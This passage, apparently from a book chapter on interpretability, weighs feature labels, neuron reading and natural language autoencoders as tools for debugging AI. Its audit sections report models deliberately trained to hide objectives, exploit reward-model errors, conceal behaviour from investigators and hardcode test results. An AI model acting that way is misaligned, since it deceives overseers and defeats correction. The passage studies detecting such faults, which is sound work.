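Even a clean edit can point to a mechanism that the model doesn't use. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues. To illustrate it with a simplified version of the robot, suppose the embedding contains two numbers. The first is 1 when a person is near and −1 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 on real footage, but the robot would stop if it rose above 0. The robot detects people some other way.

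A researcher suspects that the direction (1, 1) means "person near". She takes a picture with a person, whose embedding is (1, 0), and one without, whose embedding is (−1, 0). She moves the second embedding along her direction until it is as far along it as the first. The result is (0, 1), and the robot stops. Her direction does go with the presence of people, but the edit stopped the robot by raising the second number, which is always 0 in unedited embeddings. The test therefore doesn't show why the robot stops in normal use.

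Setting a feature to zero can also lead to the wrong conclusion that the model doesn't use it. If the model computes the same fact in two places, zeroing one feature may change nothing.

Tests that use strong edits deserve particular suspicion. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) describe an experiment in which Anthropic set a feature for "transit infrastructure" to five times its highest recorded value. When asked the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, the model originally said to walk. After the edit, it said to walk across the bridge. This shows that the feature can affect the output at a strength far beyond anything in the recorded texts, but not whether it plays any part when the model normally gives directions.

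### Features that miss what their label covers

If the label "state" appears in a list of active features, the word is probably in the text, but a missing label is less reliable evidence that something is absent.

One of the experts in Kim and colleagues' study compared feature 13256 with its neighbour, feature 13143. Feature 13143 was active on "station", "static" and "Stanford", and apparently on every word beginning with "sta" except "state". A natural label would be "words beginning with 'sta'", and passages picked from the feature's activations would all fit it. Only the comparison with feature 13256 revealed the exception. The sparsity penalty encourages such exceptions because it is lower when one specialised feature is active than when a general and a specialised feature are active together.

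Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features fail to activate on text similar to the text that activates them. They showed a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated the feature. For a watermelon feature, a new passage might mention a woman who craved watermelon during her pregnancy. They never gave the model a label, so a bad label couldn't cause these failures.

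The tested features came from an autoencoder with about a million features, built for the small model Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. People who didn't know where each passage came from judged 62 of the passages that had failed to activate a feature. They found 79% of these passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that had activated the feature, so most of the misses were due to the features rather than the passages.

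Only 6% of these well-scored features missed half or more. But Tian and colleagues had first discarded rare features and those that needed a long stretch of context, about four fifths of their sample, and the discarded features may well do worse. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders got larger, which is a drawback of adding features to get finer labels. If a feature labeled "harmful request" is one of the insensitive ones, an engineer can't conclude from its failure to activate that a request was harmless.

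Features can also be active where they shouldn't be. Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's main experiments on a smaller open model, Llama 3.1. They extracted features and steered the model with them, but the steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the edit and the context. Their coffee feature was also active on coffins, perhaps partly because the two words share their first four letters. This one example is not evidence of how common such errors are, but it shows why a test needs near misses, because coffins would hardly ever come up in randomly chosen passages.

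### One label for many features

McCann examined a published collection of 722 features in two language models, which experts had labelled by hand using only 235 different labels. The experts gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 features, and 82.1% of all features shared their label with at least one other. McCann calls this *descriptive collision*. On average, a person who knows only a feature's label is as uncertain about which feature it is as if they were choosing among about seven equally likely features.

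Some of this sharing is harmless, because the collection mixes two models and many layers, and an engineer normally knows which model and layer she is looking at. But the 101 features for plural nouns sit in only 18 places, an average of 5.6 per place. The collection also concentrates on a few grammatical topics, which makes shared labels more likely than in a random sample.

The experts often knew more than they put in the label. In their notes, they described some of the features labeled "plural nouns" as active in algebra, others in scientific writing, and others in several languages. An engineer trying to fix an error in algebra by setting one of these features to zero may pick the wrong one if she has only the label.

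Detection scores can't show whether a label distinguishes a feature from similar ones, because two features that are active on the same test passages and share a label get the same score, which can be high. McCann proposes a score that compares a feature $f$ with similar features $g$. A judge reads the label of $f$ and two passages, one that activates only $f$ and one that activates only $g$, and picks the one that fits the label better. With the label "words beginning with 'sta'", a judge would have to guess between "station" and "state", since both fit equally well. This test would have exposed the gap in feature 13143 without an expert. McCann hasn't run it at scale, and it would take roughly 32 times as many calls to the judge as a detection score.

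### Scores for features of a random network

Scores have another weakness, which shows only when researchers compare them with a baseline. According to McCann, autoencoders trained on language models with random, untrained weights get interpretability scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on real models. An untrained model can't do anything useful, so its features can't be steps in a learned computation. Other researchers left the language model intact and put random components in the autoencoder, and its scores again matched those of a trained autoencoder.

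Even a network with random weights turns the word "state" into much the same numbers each time, and an autoencoder can assign a feature to those numbers. The label "references to 'state'" then accurately describes the text, even though the network has learned nothing.

Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude only that, in several of the settings they tested, average scores don't distinguish learned computation from structure present without training. Some features of trained models surely do reflect learning, but to show this for a particular feature, researchers need a comparison with a random network or an experiment on the output. A high score alone is weak evidence that an engineer has found part of what the model learned to do.

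### Where labelling goes wrong

A label can be bad because the model that wrote it described the feature poorly, or because the feature has no coherent meaning to describe. Kim and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes for all 16,384 features of their autoencoder. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours judging between 138 and 168 cases by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest.

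| Verdict (number of features) | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Feature has no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Feature has a pattern, but the labels missed it | 801 | 1,430 | 1,410 |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

By these counts, 45% to 51% of the features have a good label, and most failures come from the autoencoder. Better instructions for the labelling model wouldn't help with a feature that has no pattern.

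The counts are less reliable than they look, partly because the classifier learned to recognise "no coherent pattern" from only 16 to 25 examples per expert. Kim and colleagues also checked the results against a reference set that one of them had labelled with help from a language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the experts' own judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. The experts' judgements do support the main finding, since they attributed 42 of 47, 36 of 45 and 39 of 45 of the failures they identified themselves to the autoencoder. But the program had picked many of those cases because they were doubtful, so they aren't a representative sample.

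Kim and colleagues also tried sorting the features by their scores alone, without the experts. Of the features without a pattern, this method classified 58% as well explained and correctly identified only 10%. The cutoff was lenient, an average score of 0.35 where guessing gives 0.5, and a stricter one might have let fewer through. Still, a person who reads the passages notices when there is no pattern, which the scores tend not to show.

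Reading a proposed label first can make it harder to judge whether the label fits. One expert saw the label "missing" for a feature, looked for that idea in the passages, found little of it and rejected the label. The expert later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed that verdict, along with two others. The other two experts, who formed their own interpretations from the passages before looking at any labels, made no such reversals.

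### The case for reading neurons directly

Nick Cammarata, whose idea started the 2023 GPT-4 labelling project, now thinks researchers gave up on neurons too soon. If his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" (15 October 2026) is right, the overlap of unrelated concepts that Balloch and many others describe is mostly an illusion, and engineers could interpret a network's own parts without a sparse autoencoder.

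His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014. It responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and a 2020 paper he co-wrote presented it as responding to unrelated things. He now says that both have a V shape. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. A revision of 30 October adds that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

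thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes the essay on a similar case in a language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops further meanings from its main one. Another neuron responded to "pr", to strings of code in web addresses, and to some Bengali. The strings turned out to be encoded words containing "pr".

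In 2023 Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The new estimate is based on a random sample of 500 neurons and has a margin of error of about four points. For the newer model Qwen3-32B, his preliminary estimate is that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

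The sample is large enough, but the standard has changed along with the tools, and thezvi warns against comparing the 1.7% and 90% figures directly. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that several of its examples still look mixed to him. The definition affects how well a label predicts a neuron's activity. For example, a scorer given the label "iy" would wrongly predict that "do it yourself" leaves that neuron inactive. Cammarata's account may explain how the neuron came to respond to both patterns, but an engineer who wants to predict when it will be active needs to know the offshoots as well as the main meaning.

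The V-shape neuron's label is better supported. The label "pointed shape" could have been proved wrong, but the near misses, a dobermann's face and a snail's shell, don't activate the neuron. This is evidence about what activates the neuron, not about what it contributes to the model's answer.

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had a clear meaning. He says people may understand some of what a neuron does but can hardly guarantee that they understand all of it. He imagines a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Someone reading the two labels would find no hint of the plan, even though both were accurate. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups.

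Cammarata expects the work to get easier over time, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours can mean. He thinks it may be simpler to map a whole network than to search it for something as vague as "deception". He calls the strongest version of this view, that reading neurons might be most of what researchers need, highly speculative. A more detailed technical paper is still to come. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, which is hopeful about the essay, says he may be right about the neurons but wrong about what follows from them.

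How much Nanda's objection matters depends on the debugging task. An engineer explaining one wrong answer can change the active neurons or features, one at a time or in small groups, until she finds the cause, and she doesn't need to name the rest. To show that a model has no hidden fault, she would need to know that her list of neurons or features leaves out nothing important, which no label score measures.

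## Audits of language models with planted or unknown faults

Researchers can hide a fault in a model and count how often investigators find it. One group trains the fault into the model, and another group, which doesn't know what the fault is, looks for it with a given set of tools. If investigators find more faults with labelled features than without them, the labels help with debugging, regardless of how they score on test passages. Those scores can't show that a list of features is complete.

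### Four teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an audit of a model with a planted fault. The fault involved reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. Researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving a high score to any recipe with chocolate in it. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about these errors through made-up documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and never admit why. The model also exploited errors outside the 47, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

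Four teams then investigated the model, starting from one of its odd behaviours. They had to explain what caused it and list other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access, failed.

The successful teams made their breakthrough by finding the small part of the training data that described the 52 errors. Labelled features were one way to find it. On the best team, a single researcher did this in 90 minutes. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and went through the active features until one led to the documents. When the researchers instead searched the training data for passages similar in meaning to that sentence, they found the documents just as well, so the result was weaker evidence than it first seemed that the features had exposed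 something the model was hiding.

Features did better than searching the training data when the starting point was an odd answer, such as an omelette recipe with chocolate in it. A search for similar training data turns up only more recipes, but some of the features active while the model writes the recipe are about errors of reward models. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that the features helped cause the model to include chocolate.

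The game can't show how much the features helped overall, because only four teams took part and they had different levels of access to the model. Anthropic also warns that a real fault may not come from a small set of documents.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger test that used an AI investigator in place of human teams. The researchers trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They trained each version either on example conversations or on documents describing its behaviour, then used a weaker or a stronger method to stop it from revealing that behaviour.

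The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the audited model in all 13 set-ups and had one extra tool in 12 of them. It audited every model 16 times in each set-up, for a total of more than 11,600 audits. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each audit and succeeded if any of them was right. Every model had a planted fault and wrong guesses were not penalized, so the results don't show how often the investigator would have reported a fault in a model that had none.

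| Tool added to chat | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, without the chat format (many prompts supplied) | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages (many prompts supplied) | 53.2% |
| Model continues an answer that somebody else began (many prompts supplied) | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with the investigator writing the prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
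| Summaries from Petri, an automatic tester | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's embeddings towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

In their March announcement, Sheshadri and colleagues gave a figure of about 37% for chat alone. The three best tools only vary the prompts and don't need access to the model's internals. Most of their advantage comes from the large and varied set of prompts that a second language model writes for them.

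Labelled features gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. The five tools that read or change embeddings did best on models that were trained on documents and discouraged from confessing by the weaker method. They averaged 46.9% on these models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger method, they averaged nearly four percentage points less than chat alone.

Labelled features clearly helped in one case. Some models had learned to be sceptical about regulating AI whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator found this bias in 1 of 16 audits of one such model with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with labelled features. The active features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. Other tools still worked better. Two of the prompting tools led to success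 in 15 of 16 audits, and activation oracles, which answer questions about an embedding, did so in 14.

### Why evidence goes unused

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained the relevant evidence, with no investigator involved. Tools that passed this check often failed to raise the success rate.

The investigator never tried text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. In other audits, the tool misled the investigator. Models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and missed behaviours it would normally have found.

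The investigator could also see the right evidence and fail to draw the conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. One of its active features was labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never tested for this kind of cheating. The label accurately described the subject but didn't mention the fault. A person or a stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might have made the connection.

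A tool's output can also describe the wrong thing. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, such as `risk_estimation` and `tool_access`. Each model's hidden rule used only one to four of the fields. An investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without a tool's output, and predicted the other 90.

When a model had learned to explain its rule truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any tool. When it gave no explanation or a false one, labelled features did not reliably help. Gradients, which measure how strongly the decision responds to each named field, raised accuracy by three to five points. Zhong and colleagues found that the less useful tools mostly reflected which fields and values were in the input, whereas gradients reflected which fields the decision depended on. Names therefore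 helped when they referred to input fields and came with a measure of each field's influence on the decision.

How much a tool helps also depends on the kind of fault. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI investigator looked for planted biases in medical models. All three tools that use a model's internals helped it find biases about race, but one of them lowered its score by 0.21 on biases about age.

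### Describing an embedding in sentences

A feature label is a few words long and stays the same wherever the feature is active. Two newer methods describe each embedding individually. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced language models that take another model's embeddings ("activations") as input and answer questions about them, such as what language a text is in. Researchers train these models to answer questions with known answers and to guess the text around an embedding.

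An oracle's answer is hard to trust by itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the embedding and answer from that text alone, which would tell an investigator little beyond what the text already shows. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), training an oracle further for a special task can leave it unable to detect particular concepts. The question put to an oracle can also suggest the answer.

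A *natural language autoencoder* doesn't need a question. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under investigation. One of them, the verbaliser, receives an embedding and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the embedding. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained the pair to minimise

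$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the embedding, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the rebuilt embedding. They report the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average embedding and 1 if it makes no errors. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The researchers used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release to look for faults that nobody had planted. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, well before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They later found such examples in the data.

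In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The free-text descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. To check this, the researchers looked at labelled features and found that those for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem.

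Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also repeated the 2025 auditing game, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator. In earlier repeats with AI investigators, labelled features helped only when the sparse autoencoder's training data included the documents about the 52 errors. This time the researchers trained both the sparse and the natural language autoencoders on general text. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), investigators without access to the model's training data found the hidden aim in 12% to 15% of audits with a natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% without one, even when they had other tools for reading embeddings.

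The labelled features showed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea of reward-model errors that connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output sometimes named that idea. The autoencoder had an advantage because its two halves began as copies of the faulty model, which had been trained on the documents. Some of the verbaliser's text may therefore come from that training rather than from the embedding. This may not matter to an investigator if the text leads to the fault.

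The result again depended on the investigators' access to data. When they could search only the early training data, which included the documents, they often found the documents almost at once, and the natural language autoencoder gave no benefit. When they could search all the data, they tended to look in data from the later stages of training, and the autoencoder helped.

### What a rebuilt embedding proves

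If the reconstructor can rebuild an embedding from a description, the description must contain information about the embedding, but the formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. To get readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude. In some early runs without this step, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving.

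The finished autoencoders don't seem to rely on a secret code, since rewording their descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. But the descriptions do contain many false statements. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Some of the unsupported claims may be true of the model, which can represent things the text doesn't state, but others were plainly wrong, such as an invented surname.

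The same descriptions were still informative enough for a language model, given nothing else, to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, unsupported claims and writing faults became more common as reconstruction improved.

Training does little to remove a false claim that doesn't affect the reconstruction. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced each of 1,517 specific claims in one released autoencoder's descriptions with a false alternative. Only about 2% of these changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because the test missed most cases in a check where the embedding was known to contain the information. Still, the reconstruction clearly depended mostly on the general topic.

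True information can also go unrewarded. In an example from Lek and colleagues, an embedding is an arrow of length 1 that points up, down, left or right with equal probability. Without a description, the reconstructor might always answer "right". Its squared error is then 0 when the arrow points right, 4 when it points left and 2 otherwise, which averages 2. If a description correctly states that the arrow is horizontal, the answer "right" has an error of 0 half the time and 4 half the time, which also averages 2, and no other answer does better. The description therefore gets no reward, even though it rules out half the possibilities.

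Engineers reading a description usually want to know whether a particular claim in it is right. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor of one released autoencoder to test this. Descriptions of the right embedding beat descriptions of other embeddings in all 320 comparisons. But they beat copies of themselves with one claim falsified only 60.2% of the time, which isn't reliably better than guessing in a sample of 35. The test used claims that anyone could check against the conversation, but claims about the model's plans or motives, which are harder to check, matter more in an audit.

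*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an experiment is a better test of faithfulness, because changing an internal state can show whether it has the role that the explanation gives it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran some experiments of this kind. In one of their experiments, Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, and the description of its internal state mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related edits, rebuilt embeddings from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's own embedding. The new line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This result supports the description's claim about the planned rhyme, but not its quotations of lines that weren't in the prompt.

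The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for themes that recur at several places in a text, and checking them by other means. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that every ability they tested improved early in training, but some later declined while reconstruction kept improving, so longer training isn't a simple remedy. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

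### Faults that nobody planted

A planted fault may be unusually easy to find, because training on one narrow behaviour can leave clear traces in the embeddings. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked instead at mistakes that nobody had planted. In one example, the open model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing the function `randomNum`, which multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down, and adds its second input. `randomNum(10, 2)` therefore returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9.

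The script named its two inputs `max` and `min`. `min` is accurate, but `max` is misleading because the function can return numbers larger than that input. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers, and in 1 of 30 after an AI investigator renamed the inputs `a` and `b`. The names had misled the model much as `distance_to_person` misled the robot's engineer.

Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such cases and used them to test three tools: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and labelled features. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and judged whether the change would affect the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its judgements, nor did they help when models from two other companies were the judge.

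The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and what the edit would change. But the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. An engineer who knows that an embedding contains "maximum" and "range" still doesn't know that renaming an input would fix the answer. The test excluded tools that intervene on the model because using them is close to running the experiment itself, though in practice an engineer with access to the model would run that experiment. A full investigation by an AI agent, with 5 to 15 edits, cost about one to two dollars.

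### Descriptions of a training run, tested on people

The investigators in these larger tests were AI systems, so the success rates are only indirect evidence about human engineers. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested feature-based descriptions on people. They had trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances and betrayal, and wanted to know how its behaviour changed over thousands of games.

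They ran the game records through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder, so the features describe what the player wrote rather than the player's own embeddings. A language model labelled the features whose activity changed during training and grouped similar ones. For comparison, other language models summarised the records and proposed changes of their own.

The features revealed real faults. The player earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during certain phases, and one feature showed that the player had begun sending duplicates. While checking this by hand, the researchers found that it also wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. In a second training run, which failed to improve, a feature for correctly ending a phase of the game stayed flat. This feature differed between the two runs from the sixth batch of games onward, three batches before their scores diverged.

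Three developers of the training environment then rated the descriptions without knowing where they came from. Separately, AI judges tried to identify which of two short excerpts came from later in training, with and without a description.

| Source of the descriptions | Experts found them helpful | Experts found them clear and easy to apply | Descriptions that significantly helped the AI judges |
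|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 |
| Groups of features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 |

The summaries the experts preferred were the least useful to the judges, partly because they describe strategies that develop over a whole game, which a 250-token excerpt can't show. Still, the experts' approval didn't predict whether a description would help with this task.

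Finally, 32 volunteers did the same task with 18 of the descriptions. Without a description, they were right about 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Seven of the 12 feature-based descriptions raised their accuracy, and five lowered it. Only one of the six descriptions from summaries raised it. The best description was about dividing the map into "your area" and "my area", and everyone who used it answered correctly. Yan and colleagues conclude that features which seem interesting and helpful may be "worse than useless" to people.

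One of the harmful descriptions was that the player uses foreign languages more often as training goes on. It raised the AI judges' accuracy by 34 percentage points but lowered the volunteers' by 28, to 20%. The researchers note that several of the volunteers' excerpts contained no foreign words. People would have had to guess on those, which would give a score near 50% rather than 20%. Chance may explain the remaining gap, because the volunteers gave only 277 answers, about 15 for each description.

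## Case reports from medicine, driving and lending

People have also used named variables to investigate AI systems in medicine, driving and lending. These cases show what experts do with a readable state when they have time and a strong reason to look, which an experiment with ten photographs can't. But the evidence is biased toward named variables, because people tend to write about the strange rules they find in readable models and can't report the ones they overlook. The cases also lack a control group, since nobody gave a second team the same fault in a system without named variables. The best available substitute is to work out what such a system would have shown in each case.

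### Asthma in a pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large American research project trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of the models consisted of readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

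The data did contain this pattern. Patients with asthma who came in with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients overall. The input named "asthma" was accurate, but the output's name, "risk of death", was misleading. In these records it meant the risk after the care hospitals usually gave, whereas the project needed the risk for somebody who might be sent home. A hospital that followed the model could have withheld the treatment that had kept asthma patients alive.

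The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of records, a network gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor 86% of the time. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs, did so 77% of the time. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one negative weight to zero or a positive number.

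They could also have repaired the networks, for example by retraining them without the asthma input, but decided against it because the networks might have had similar faults that they didn't know about. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got more intensive treatment, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

Caruana and colleagues infer from the rule-based model that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern. This would have been simple to test directly, because the networks also received asthma as a named input. A researcher could change "asthma" from yes to no in a patient's record and see whether the predicted risk went up. A program could do the same for every other input. This fault would therefore have been easier to find in the networks than the story suggests, but a fault that appears only when several inputs have certain values together would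 have been harder to find.

A network that used only x-ray images would have been even harder to check, because it would have had no asthma value to change. Researchers would have had to suspect a problem with asthma first, then gather images of patients with asthma and compare the network's predictions with doctors' expectations.

The project chose a less accurate model out of caution. Ranking patients less accurately also puts some of them at risk, and nobody measured which choice would have harmed more people.

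### Repairing the asthma term

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a generalized additive model, the readable kind used in the census study, on records of 14,199 patients from the same project, with 46 inputs each. It computes a score

$$s = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

and turns it into a probability of death, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Each $f_j$ is the curve for one input, and each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for a pair of inputs. The model has 46 curves and 10 heat maps. By the same ranking measure it scored 85.8%, compared with 84.3% for logistic regression and 84.6% for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Here the readable model was the most accurate of those tested.

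The asthma curve again wrongly lowered the predicted risk. Suppose a patient's other terms add up to −2.0 and asthma contributes −0.5 (these numbers are invented).

| Asthma term | Score | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| As learned, −0.5 | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| Removed, 0 | −2.0 | 11.9% |
| Redrawn by a doctor, +0.5 | −1.5 | 18.2% |

Caruana and colleagues suggest either removing the term or having an expert redraw its curve. They had shifted each curve to average zero over the training patients, so an engineer can delete one without raising or lowering all the scores.

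The records contain few, if any, asthma patients who went without intensive treatment, so they can't be used to work out how high the redrawn curve should be. They can't be used to confirm the repair either, because the asthma patients in the test set also received that treatment. A corrected model may look less accurate on that set even if it is safer. Other inputs may also carry part of the same pattern. "Wheezing" is one of the 46 inputs, and deleting the asthma term doesn't change its curve.

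The model also predicted a lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too get earlier and more aggressive care. Nobody in the 1990s project had recognized these patterns, even though the project had readable models. Those models may not have contained the patterns, or people may have overlooked them, as most of the data scientists did with the false spike at age 38.

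Another of the model's curves led the researchers to a misleading variable name. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, the range that includes nearly all healthy adults. The researchers found that no patient had a recorded value in that range. For 91% of the patients, `heart_rate` was 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that somebody had assumed it was normal, not that the patient had no heartbeat. The curve helped the researchers notice the problem, but they had to check the data to learn what the 0 meant.

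This kind of inspection gets harder as models grow. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the model had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues looked at three patients and the six terms that added most to each patient's predicted risk, rather than at the whole model. A fault like the asthma one wouldn't appear in such a list, because a term that wrongly lowers a patient's risk would rank at the bottom.

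### The object classes in the Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's log, which contained a named class for each detected object and the path the software expected the object to take.

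| Seconds before impact | Class given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
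| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The car's sensors tracked her for the whole 5.6 seconds. But the software predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions, and it stopped using those positions whenever the class changed.

In an invented example, the software locates a person 6.0, 5.3 and then 4.6 metres from the car's path, at half-second intervals. She is approaching at 1.4 metres per second and will then reach the path in about 3.3 seconds. If the software reclassifies her at the third measurement, it keeps only the 4.6-metre position. It can't compute a speed from one position, so she appears to be standing still.

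The class also led to wrong predictions because it determined where the software predicted an object would go. The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, it had kept one class long enough to use a little history, but it still predicted that she would move along the lane instead of across it. It predicted no destination for objects classed as "other". According to the NTSB, the software never classed her as a pedestrian because its design didn't allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

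The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was doing 43 miles per hour and had roughly 22 metres left. Even if the brakes had immediately reached the maximum the software allowed, the car would have needed about 27 metres to stop. The software then delayed braking for a full second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety operator was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe if she had been watching the road.

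Investigators could use the log to locate the software fault precisely. The class names misidentified the woman, but they were faithful because the path predictions depended on them. An investigator could see that the prediction reset at the moment the class changed. Explaining the reset also required knowing the rule about earlier positions, which people had written and could describe.

Afterwards, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This is limited evidence that the repair works, because Uber ran the test, used only the situation it had been trying to fix, and made several changes at once. Since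 the new version classified her correctly, the simulation also doesn't show what would happen if the class kept changing.

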